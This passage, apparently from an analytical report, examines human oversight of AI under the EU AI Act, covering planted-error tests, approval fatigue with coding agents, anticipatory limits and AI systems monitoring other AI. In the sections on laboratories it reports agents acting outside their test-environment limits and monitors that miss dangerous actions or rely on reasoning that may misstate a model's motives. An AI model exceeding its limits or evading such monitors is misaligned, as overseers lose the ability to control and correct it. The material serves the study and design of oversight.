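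Article 14 of the AI Act covers power, knowledge and, less directly, self-control, but it contains little about intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the Act's fines encourage people to comply. But the company pays those fines, and the recruiter's targets still reward speed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making oversight work motivating and satisfying, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests or bad intentions.

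The four conditions are more useful for working out why an overseer failed than for measuring whether oversight is effective. If a recruiter isn't allowed to change the shortlist, more training won't help, nor will more authority if they can't recognise a foreign qualification. The conditions are hard to use as a measurement because, on this account, an overseer has sufficient knowledge if they know enough to achieve the purpose of oversight. You can't tell that in advance from a job description, and a recruiter who misses most errors may turn out not to have known enough.

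### Green's case for evidence before deployment

Green doubts that lawmakers can make human oversight work by specifying it better. The 41 policies in Green's review restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise the discretion of staff, or require "meaningful" human input. The last is the most demanding, because the reviewer must be able to override the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that none of these measures reliably helps. Judges can already override risk scores, and many do it badly. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

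Later experiments mostly support Green's view of the average overseer, but some overseers do well, including the tenth of judges who beat their algorithm and the call screeners in Allegheny County, whom Green acknowledges as an exception.

Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, but if it is, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the court's concerns about accuracy and due process. If an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often,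 it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Green adds that even a perfect reviewer couldn't fix a system that violates people's rights when it works as intended.

The alternative is "institutional oversight", in which a public agency has to make its case before it uses an algorithm:

1. The agency justifies using an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could largely make routine decisions by itself, while people alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is unreliable.
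2. If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency tests the combination in experiments, preferably with members of the public first and then with the staff who will use it. It also plans how to monitor them after the launch.
3. The agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

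The agency carries the burden of proof throughout. Without evidence that its staff can do the job, everyone should assume that they can't.

The demand for evidence is more convincing than the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. It assumes only that some reviewers help, others do harm, and nobody can tell which without testing them. But laboratory results may not carry over to the workplace, and where evidence is lacking, Green would usually leave the decision to people, who may be worse. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment discriminated without any AI. The proposal also covers only public agencies, so it wouldn't apply to the supermarket chain.

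### Oversight in layers

Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output, so much of the criticism doesn't apply to the framework from Gaube and colleagues, in which the real-time reviewer is one of several safeguards. A recruiter who reads 30 applications is unlikely to notice that the CV tool marks down career breaks, but an analyst who compares 5,000 applications from all the chain's stores could see it easily. A compliance officer could then suspend the tool everywhere. People in one layer of the framework can also alert another layer to risks they can't deal with themselves. For example, a radiologist who keeps correcting the same kind of report might tell a safety officer, and a governance committee might then limit the tool to certain groups of patients.

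This answers the objection that oversight asks too much of one person well, but it has limits. People in the systemic and compliance layers mostly work with data about past cases, so they often act after someone has suffered harm. They also depend on what the real-time layer records. A warning is useless if the people who receive it do nothing, as happened with Sandra Palmen's memo in the Dutch tax administration. The four conditions apply to managers and compliance officers as much as to front-line reviewers.

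Layers of oversight can also blur responsibility. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who monitors a system, which signals they receive, what authority they have and when they intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. It also has a field for the overseers' intentions, which Article 14 largely omits. The template is useful for finding gaps before a system goes live, but filling it in well doesn't show that anyone would notice an error.

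### Checklists and performance tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation complies. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to confirm that a recruiter has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but it shows only that the measures exist, and a recruiter who passes every item could still catch no errors.

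In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count how many wrong outputs they notice and whether their overrides are correct. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. The test requires money and people who can run experiments, and the result may not hold for a different job or system. It isn't clear how often an organisation should repeat the test, or whether it should do so after a software update or a change of staff.

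There is also no agreed threshold for effective oversight, and for some errors there is no agreed right answer because definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it did as the best possible option.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a performance test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would miss the worst cases. The manager who approved 200 rejections in an hour might work for a company with perfect paperwork, which would wrongly get a clear pass on the checklist, so no test would follow. It would be better to require a test when the possible harm is serious, or when time stamps suggest that reviewers aren't reading the files.

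Auditors may rely on checklists to assess human oversight unless they are told to test it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into activities an assessor can carry out. It classes each as a control, which checks processes and documents, or a test, which measures behaviour. All seven activities for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over manually. For technical robustness and safety, five of the seven are tests. An assessor who followed this scheme would test the software without testing whether the person overseeing it catches its mistakes.

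### Why testers plant errors

Waiting for natural errors takes too long when the system is accurate. If the CV tool gets 1% of its results wrong, a test needs about 10,000 applications to include 100 errors. Recruiters who spend five minutes on each would need about 833 hours to review them. Someone would also have to determine the right answer in all 10,000 cases to know which 100 were wrong.

A much smaller test wouldn't be precise enough. A recruiter who catches 6 of 10 errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83% (95% confidence interval). If the recruiter catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%.

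Testers can save most of this time by planting errors. If they put 100 wrong results into a batch of 1,000 applications, the review takes 83 hours. But recruiters will probably look harder if they find a mistake in one file in ten rather than one in a hundred. To keep errors rare, the chain could give 20 recruiters 250 applications each, with five planted errors per person. That would measure how well the team does, though five errors are too few to judge any individual.

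The test result also depends on which errors are planted. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most spelling mistakes but missed most errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A software company that plants misspelt names will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Someone with no stake in the outcome should choose the errors, preferably from mistakes the system has actually made.

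Planted errors help to measure the detection rate but not the false override rate (how often overseers change correct results), which is just as important for an accurate system. If the system has a 1% error rate and recruiters detect 60% of those errors, review reduces total errors only if recruiters wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of correct results. If they wrongly change 3 of 1,000 correct results in a test, the observed rate of 0.3% is below that limit, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, so the test couldn't rule out that review was adding errors. For very accurate systems, it may be more realistic to test whether overseers catch the most harmful mistakes than to prove that they reduce the total number.

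### Planting errors at work

Airport security already uses planted errors in live operation. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep overseers alert, since people pay less attention when real errors are rare. It also gives overseers feedback that most people who review AI never get.

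Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is more cautious and would allow planted errors only in test environments, because one in live use could cause a real mistake. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems, for the employer or hospital to use before launch and in training. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose.

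AESIA's caution makes sense for insulin, but staff in a test environment usually know they are being tested and may concentrate more than they do in normal work. Live testing is more realistic, and it can be safe if a missed error has no consequences. The supermarket chain could add fictional applicants to a real vacancy and remove them before anyone gets an interview. A hospital would need software that reliably blocks any planted dose a doctor approves, and a patient could be hurt if that software failed.

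AESIA also usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, because harm may be hard to reverse by the time someone corrects a decision. Baum and Laux, however, prefer a well-made switch to a gate. A forced-error test could help choose between the two arrangements for a particular system by comparing how many errors the same staff catch under each.

### The EDPS report and checklist

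The EDPS's 2025 report examines 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight: two about the technology, seven about how people and systems interact, and three about how people behave. Many correspond to one of the four conditions, such as the assumptions that operators have the authority to decide, know what to do and have fitting intentions. Others concern the system itself, and overseers could not correct them by being more careful.

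A system may not hand over a case it can't handle reliably. For example, a benefits system might receive income records that conflict with what an applicant declared. Unless its designers have built it to detect such conflicts and alert someone, it will decide the case like any other, and the overseer may never see it. People and machines also don't necessarily make up for each other's weaknesses. Boeing assumed that an automatic system on the 737 MAX would handle routine adjustments while pilots dealt with anything unusual. But the pilots had limited information and training on the system. They struggled to override it when it pushed the nose down, and two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

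Like Green, the EDPS questions the assumption that oversight can make up for a poor system. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Watson's providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. The EDPS concludes that public evaluation and approval before deployment should complement human oversight, which is close to Green's proposal. It also calls for standard ways to measure how well overseers perform.

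The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, goes some way towards this. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and not a formal test of compliance. Unlike the simple checklists that Langer and colleagues criticise, it includes items about performance. Institutions can check whether they:

- track error detection and how often staff override the system;
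- regularly inject anomalies, where this is safe, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond;
- test operators' decisions without the system's help;
- limit the number of cases per shift;
- let operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

The EDPS doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum workload. An institution could therefore satisfy the criterion for measuring error detection even if it found that its staff catch almost no errors.

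Good figures can also mislead managers who read them separately. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Staff catch 60% of planted errors and override 200 outputs. If they catch real errors at the same rate, 60 of the overrides correct mistakes and the other 140 change correct outputs. The institution then has 180 mistakes, 40 missed and 140 added, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the outputs. Managers can detect this problem with the checklist's two example measures if someone also estimates how often the system is wrong.

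The checklist also suggests auditing a sample of decision logs, such as 10%. If the supermarket chain rechecked 57 of its 570 rejections, and 20 of the 570 were unfair, the sample would contain two unfair rejections on average, with about a 12% chance of containing none. Even an auditor who found two might not realise that career breaks were the common factor. The EDPS accepts that sampling is a compromise, because it usually happens after the decision has taken effect and leaves most people's cases unchecked. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

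### The missing standard

Technical standards could provide the thresholds that all this guidance lacks. The most relevant is a draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. European standards bodies were still developing it when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. If the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

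That presumption would make the standard's content important. If the standard lists only features such as stop buttons and training courses, a provider could gain the presumption without showing that anyone can catch its system's errors. A single required detection rate for every system would also be a poor solution, because missing a brain bleed is a very different mistake from missing a job applicant. The standard could instead require providers to publish the results of a planted-error test and explain why the detection rate is acceptable for the intended use. Sterz and colleagues point out that a court could still find the oversight ineffective, whatever the standard contained.

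### What the records must show

Tests show how overseers perform in general, but a rejected applicant who goes to court needs to know what happened in one case, possibly years earlier. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that ordinary logs often don't contain enough information to answer such questions. A basic log records that an action took place, when it happened and whether the system permitted it. To establish that a person could have intervened, the record must also show that someone had the authority to do so at that moment and enough time to use it.

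Making the log tamper-proof doesn't solve the problem. It proves that nobody altered the entry, but not that the recruiter had permission to change the shortlist that day. For the CV tool, a useful record would have to answer at least these questions:

| Question | What the record must contain | What a basic log might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Could the recruiter change the result? | The recruiter's permissions at the time, and whether the override control worked | The name of the person who approved it |
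| Was there enough time? | When the result appeared, when it took effect, and how many other cases were waiting | The time of approval |
| Could the recruiter judge the case? | The score and explanation as they appeared on the screen, and which documents the recruiter could open | The final score |
| Did the recruiter change anything? | Both the tool's proposal and the person's decision | The final decision |

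The first two rows follow Janssen's argument. AESIA recommends the contents of the last row, which might have helped Uber in Amsterdam. The row on judging the case matters because overseers may rely on other documents, as Allegheny County's call screeners could when the score was wrong. A log that kept only the score would have made their decisions look arbitrary.

Janssen claims only that such records are necessary. A company could falsify them, and a recruiter with ample time and authority may still have approved the rejection without thinking. Evidence of which files the recruiter opened, and for how long, would help show whether a real review took place. Janssen plans an experiment in which three groups of experts try to answer questions like these from records with different levels of detail, but had no results to report in July 2026.

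Companies also need to keep records long enough to use them in legal disputes. A company that deletes its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum may no longer have them when a dispute reaches court.

More detailed records can also discourage overrides, as happened at Polish job centres. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must file a report after each override may leave errors alone if they think they can't justify the change. An employer can reduce this effect by recording approvals in as much detail as overrides and asking for reasons in a random sample of both.

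## Can people oversee AI agents?

A recruiter who uses the supermarket chain's CV tool gets one result per applicant and can accept or change it. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its own between instructions. A person could therefore intervene at hundreds of points, few of which look more important than the rest.

Suppose the chain replaces the CV tool with a recruiting agent. For each of the 600 applications, the agent reads the CV, looks up qualifications, emails the applicant a question, files the answer and updates a ranking. This takes about eight actions per application, or about 4,800 in total. If the agent finishes in an eight-hour day, it takes an action every six seconds. A recruiter who spent 18 seconds approving each one, like the manager with 200 rejections, would need 24 hours. Three recruiters doing nothing else could finish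 in eight hours, but 18 seconds is too little time to read a CV.

Errors also accumulate over a task. If each action is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, an agent has about a 92% chance of completing an eight-step task without a mistake, but only about a 37% chance for a 100-step task. Real agents correct some of their own mistakes, so they may do better. An early mistake can also make later steps look right, which is a harder problem for an overseer. If the agent misreads a year of parental leave as a dismissal, the low ranking it gives the candidate five steps later is consistent with the file, so a recruiter who checks only the ranking has no reason to object.

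Some harm isn't visible in any single step an agent takes. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision.

Agents also usually change who does the overseeing. A hospital can ask a senior radiologist to audit a colleague's diagnoses. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user who gives an agent a task also has to approve its actions, and that user wants the task finished.

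### How software developers supervise agents

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who adopted agents early. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They described four kinds of oversight work:

- **Setting limits beforehand.** One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone.
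- **Planning with the agent.** Developers agreed on a design and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately.
- **Monitoring the agent as it works.** They rarely did this, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unless something seemed wrong, such as an unusually long run.
- **Reviewing the result.** They read the changed code and ran tests, and had to start again each time the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts as well.

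To save time on review, developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they had learned within the past month, decided that the code "looked legit", and shipped it. That developer had the time and authority to object but may have lacked the knowledge to do so.

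Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Some are better than others. Passing tests are decent evidence that the code works if a person has checked that they cover what the software should do, but much weaker evidence if the agent wrote both the code and the tests. The interviews can't measure how many errors each shortcut let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made skipping live monitoring safer than it would be on a task lasting many hours.

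Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners from a survey of 50 people in a Swiss university's alumni network. One of them, a software architect, estimated that reviewing AI-generated work takes three to four times as long as generating it. An engineer quoted in the AI company Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four agent sessions at once. If the architect's ratio held for those sessions, an hour of continuous generation in all of them would require 9 to 16 hours of review. The engineer doesn't attempt this much review, and goes back to checking each step only for work that affects other teams.

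The practitioners had moved much of the effort into specifications and automatic checks. The architect's team spent about two thirds of its time refining specifications before the agent started. Other teams turned recurring review comments into automatic checks that reject code that breaks a rule, and kept human review for questions such as whether a change suits the overall design. This kind of layered oversight can fail. One manager described a project in which AI-generated changes accumulated for months without enough review, until the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it.

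These are small samples, and one of the five interviewees later became a co-author of the study. But the volume of code makes the participants' main complaint plausible. Stolze and Strässle cite industry-wide evidence that AI now produces more code than people can inspect in full. At that volume, the line-by-line reading that some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants still did can't cover everything. One study Stolze and Strässle cite examined 302,600 code changes attributed to AI on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that quality problems introduced by AI persisted and accumulated, though it doesn't show how carefully anyone had reviewed the changes.

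### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the competing tool Cursor, note the same problem.

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A plan lets people make a single decision about the whole task, so they may find it easier to judge and more worth the effort.

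By itself, the 97% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a planted-error test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A recruiter who approved 200 actions an hour would reach 50 requests in 15 minutes.

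The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The decline during sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were low from the start.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

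Experienced users seem to be giving up step-by-step approval of AI agents' actions. An Anthropic study from February 2026, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. These interruptions show that at least some experienced users were still watching the agent as they moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

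### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents gradually damage the abilities that overseers need. Someone who approves an agent's actions has to know the task, follow what the agent has done so far and stay alert. People lose these abilities when a machine does the work, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that training may make the next version of an agent harder to oversee. Companies often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well, so if tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward such summaries.

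Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention within a session. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any agent has become harder to oversee in this way. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that people can adapt to some extent.

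Their proposed remedies include:

- grouping related actions so that the user reviews them together;
- planting known errors and giving users a break or retraining when they miss them;
- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI;
- giving approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it.

Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion to group actions looks promising, because users reject plans much more often than single requests. Their suggestion that users record their own view before seeing the agent's has less support, since doing so didn't improve clinicians' scores in Everett and colleagues' trial. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring how people review amounts to workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

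### Setting limits in advance

Mitchell and colleagues want people to assess an agent's actions while it works. Baum and colleagues think that continuous review of this kind defeats the purpose of using an agent, while looking back at overall patterns comes too late to prevent some harm. They propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which the person responsible for the agent decides beforehand how it may act and when it must stop. That person writes down four kinds of instruction, which for the recruiting agent might look like this:

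- **Purposes.** Find 30 suitable candidates for the store manager's job.
- **Boundaries.** Don't contact current employers, search social media or send rejections.
- **Considerations.** Don't count career breaks against anyone, and give weight to experience outside retail.
- **Triggers for handing over to a person.** Stop if an applicant mentions a disability, if a foreign qualification is unfamiliar, or if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's.

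After each run, the recruiter inspects what happened and revises the instructions. If the triggers sent the recruiter 30 applicants and each took ten minutes, reviewing them would take five hours. Rereading a sample of 57 rejections at five minutes each would take almost another five, for a total of about ten hours of actual reading instead of 24 hours of clicking.

But the triggers help only if they fire when needed, and none of those listed would catch the parental leave that the agent misread as a dismissal. Setting limits in advance shifts part of the job of detecting errors from the recruiter to the software, so somebody has to test the triggers with planted cases, as they would test a recruiter.

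The agent also has to stay within its limits. Several participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study felt they had little control over their agents, and one complained that an agent would forget an important technical decision hours after making it. Baum and colleagues accept that current systems may fall short. They think an agent must be able to take in the reasons behind its limits, leave records that let a person see patterns, and apply revisions promptly. If a high-risk agent lacks these abilities and effective oversight depends on them, the organisation should postpone using it.

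They also propose that whoever sets the limits should have to explain any harm within their area of responsibility, even if they did nothing wrong. They distinguish this duty from blame, and say the provider must also answer if the agent ignored reasonable limits. The distinction makes sense in theory, but a recruiter whose employer dictated most of the limits could easily end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers may constrain what people can write and that written limits could become "oversight theatre". Their account is philosophical, and nobody has yet tested whether applying it reduces harm.

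### Would this satisfy Article 14?

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover most coding agents, but they would cover the recruiting agent. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, and match it to four of the five abilities the article requires of overseers. The examples and gaps in the table are illustrations for the recruiting agent.

| Ability required by Article 14 | What the recruiting agent could provide | Remaining gap |
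|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Records that show patterns across applicants | A weekly inspection may come too late |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing specific | Baum and colleagues don't match this ability to any part of their proposal |
| Interpret the output | An account of which considerations led to each ranking | The account may not be accurate |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A delay before any rejection goes out | Nobody can unsend an email |
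| Intervene or stop the system | Triggers and a stop control | Someone must be on duty to respond |

The gap on automation bias matters because a recruiter can accept a tidy activity report as uncritically as a tidy ranking.

Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues treat setting the limits and inspecting the results as part of each period of use. This is convincing if the recruiter inspects the agent's work every evening, but much less so if the agent runs for a month on the same instructions. Their proposal could probably satisfy Article 14 if the agent held back irreversible actions and a competent person was available to respond to the triggers. Written limits alone would not be enough, and Baum and colleagues don't suggest otherwise. The proposal also could not replace the two-person check on biometric identification, which applies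 to every match.

Complying with Article 14 also wouldn't settle the question under the GDPR. If the agent rejected people by itself within preset limits, the rejections would probably still be solely automated decisions, because no person would have considered each applicant's data. If a person spent five minutes reading each of the 570 rejected applications, it would take 47.5 hours and use up most of the time the agent saved.

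The software company and the supermarket chain would share responsibility for the limits. Under Article 14, the software company would have to build an agent that can follow limits, keep usable records and stop. Under Article 26, the supermarket chain would have to assign a competent overseer and use the agent according to its instructions, which could include writing suitable limits. Baum and colleagues note that the software company might help by supplying default limits and triggers.

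The chain could also become the provider by configuring the agent. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the software company designed the agent to accept each employer's selection criteria and assessed it on that basis, entering those criteria should count as ordinary use. The chain would probably become the provider if it connected the agent to its payroll system and let the agent dismiss staff. Many real configurations will fall between these two cases, and Baum and colleagues consider the threshold unsettled.

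### What laboratories do

AI laboratories run agents on a much larger scale than any supermarket does. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that agents acted outside the limits of their test environments in 2026, and that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of its most advanced training after one such incident.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run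 that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal.

These measures put people mainly on the loop and at the points between stages, where they have time to think. The central stop is a good example of the switch that Baum and Laux prefer to a gate. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. At one action every six seconds, the recruiting agent could take five more actions in that time, and it might have taken thousands before anyone noticed a problem. These descriptions come from the company, so they show what it has set up but not how well people use it.

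### Using AI to monitor AI

Since people can't watch every action, laboratories increasingly have other AI systems do it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. OpenAI replayed a small number of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved, and found that its new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only some that OpenAI considered minor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring requires 20% more computing.

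Anthropic's results suggest that having a person approve whatever the automated check lets through would add very little safety. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers had refused only six of those. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The comparison leaves out how often each would have blocked a harmless command, so it can't show which made fewer mistakes overall.

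The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11%. The benefit would disappear if the check led people to run nearly eight times as many risky actions, because the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. Anthropic reports that teams using the check submit about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

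Someone also has to evaluate the monitor. This is easier than watching an agent, because rested specialists can test the monitor on a sample, using errors they planted. Anthropic had an outside firm, Apollo Research, attack its automated check with simulated harmful actions, including a set that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Such a test works only for the kinds of harm that the testers think of.

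AI monitors can also share a weakness with human reviewers, since a model's written reasoning could mislead both in the same way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes expanded monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web.

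Even a very accurate monitor of the recruiting agent would leave some work to people. It could check thousands of actions against the chain's written limits and report every time the agent marked someone down for a career break. But if nobody had thought to write a limit against this, the monitor might report nothing, and a person would have to notice who was missing from the shortlist.

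## Do practitioners worry about oversight as much as experts do?

When researchers ask about AI at work, many practitioners say that too few people check it. Experts who study AI risk share the concern, but they rank weapons, cyberattacks and concentrated power above people relying too much on AI. The two groups answered different questions, so this doesn't show that practitioners worry more. The clearer difference is that practitioners mostly want more people involved, while researchers more often doubt that the people already involved can catch mistakes.

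### How 272 experts ranked AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

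The experts considered 24 risks, two of which come close to weak oversight:

- **Overreliance and unsafe use** covers people who trust or depend on AI too much, including emotionally, and people who use it inappropriately in critical situations such as a medical emergency.
- **Loss of human agency and autonomy** covers people handing key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce human control, which may leave people feeling powerless or less able to think for themselves.

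Neither category matches human oversight exactly. Overreliance includes a radiologist who misses a bleed because the program didn't mark it, but also a teenager who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, weighting each level by the points it received. An expert who thought negligible and catastrophic harm equally likely would give a risk a score of 3, the same as an expert who was certain of substantial harm.

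The experts did this twice for each risk, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

People rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise; 111 people rated overreliance and 127 rated loss of human agency. A separate question asked everyone to choose the three risks that concerned them most.

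### Eighth by concern, 20th by severity

Overreliance ranked eighth of 24 risks among the experts' top concerns but only 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%. The fifth-ranked risk was chosen by 21.6%, so at most that share of experts included overreliance in their three top concerns. No risk was chosen by much more than a quarter of the experts, so they didn't agree on any single priority. Loss of human agency wasn't in the top five for either concern or severity.

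Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap between eighth and 20th. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk outside someone's field may come to mind easily without being especially severe. Most of the panel didn't claim expertise in overreliance but could still choose it as a top concern.

The severity scale also suits overreliance badly. Its ten areas of harm include deaths, financial loss, discrimination and privacy, but none directly covers lost skills, weaker judgment or emotional dependence. One expert chose overreliance as a top concern because of a "gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment", a harm with no obvious place on the scale.

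The five-year limit may also matter, particularly for loss of human agency. One expert who chose that risk expected society to neglect it until 2030, even though those years might offer the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes. Someone can reasonably be very concerned about a risk now and expect most of the harm to come later.

Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. Each risk had its own group of specialist raters, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so a risk could rank higher simply because its raters were more pessimistic.

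The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including those ranked low on this list, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic safeguards. For overreliance, that means at least a 5% chance of a million deaths or comparable damage. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating such figures as real frequencies, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The figures are more useful for comparing risks than for predicting how many people will be harmed.

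Past oversight failures also look serious on this scale. Robodebt's unlawful debts totalled about A$1.76 billion, which would count as "severe", one level below catastrophic. Weak oversight was only part of the cause, however.

### Could weak oversight still be a central risk?

If a central risk is one of the few most likely to cause mass harm, the severity ranking is evidence that overreliance is not one. The raters all claimed to know the subject, and specialists tend to overstate the importance of their field rather than understate it.

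The best reply is that weak oversight allows other risks to cause harm. Suppose the supermarket chain's CV tool marks down women and a recruiter approves its rejections without reading them. An expert would probably count the harm as discrimination, although a competent review might have prevented it. The list of risks makes this more likely because it places each documented risk only in the best-fitting category.

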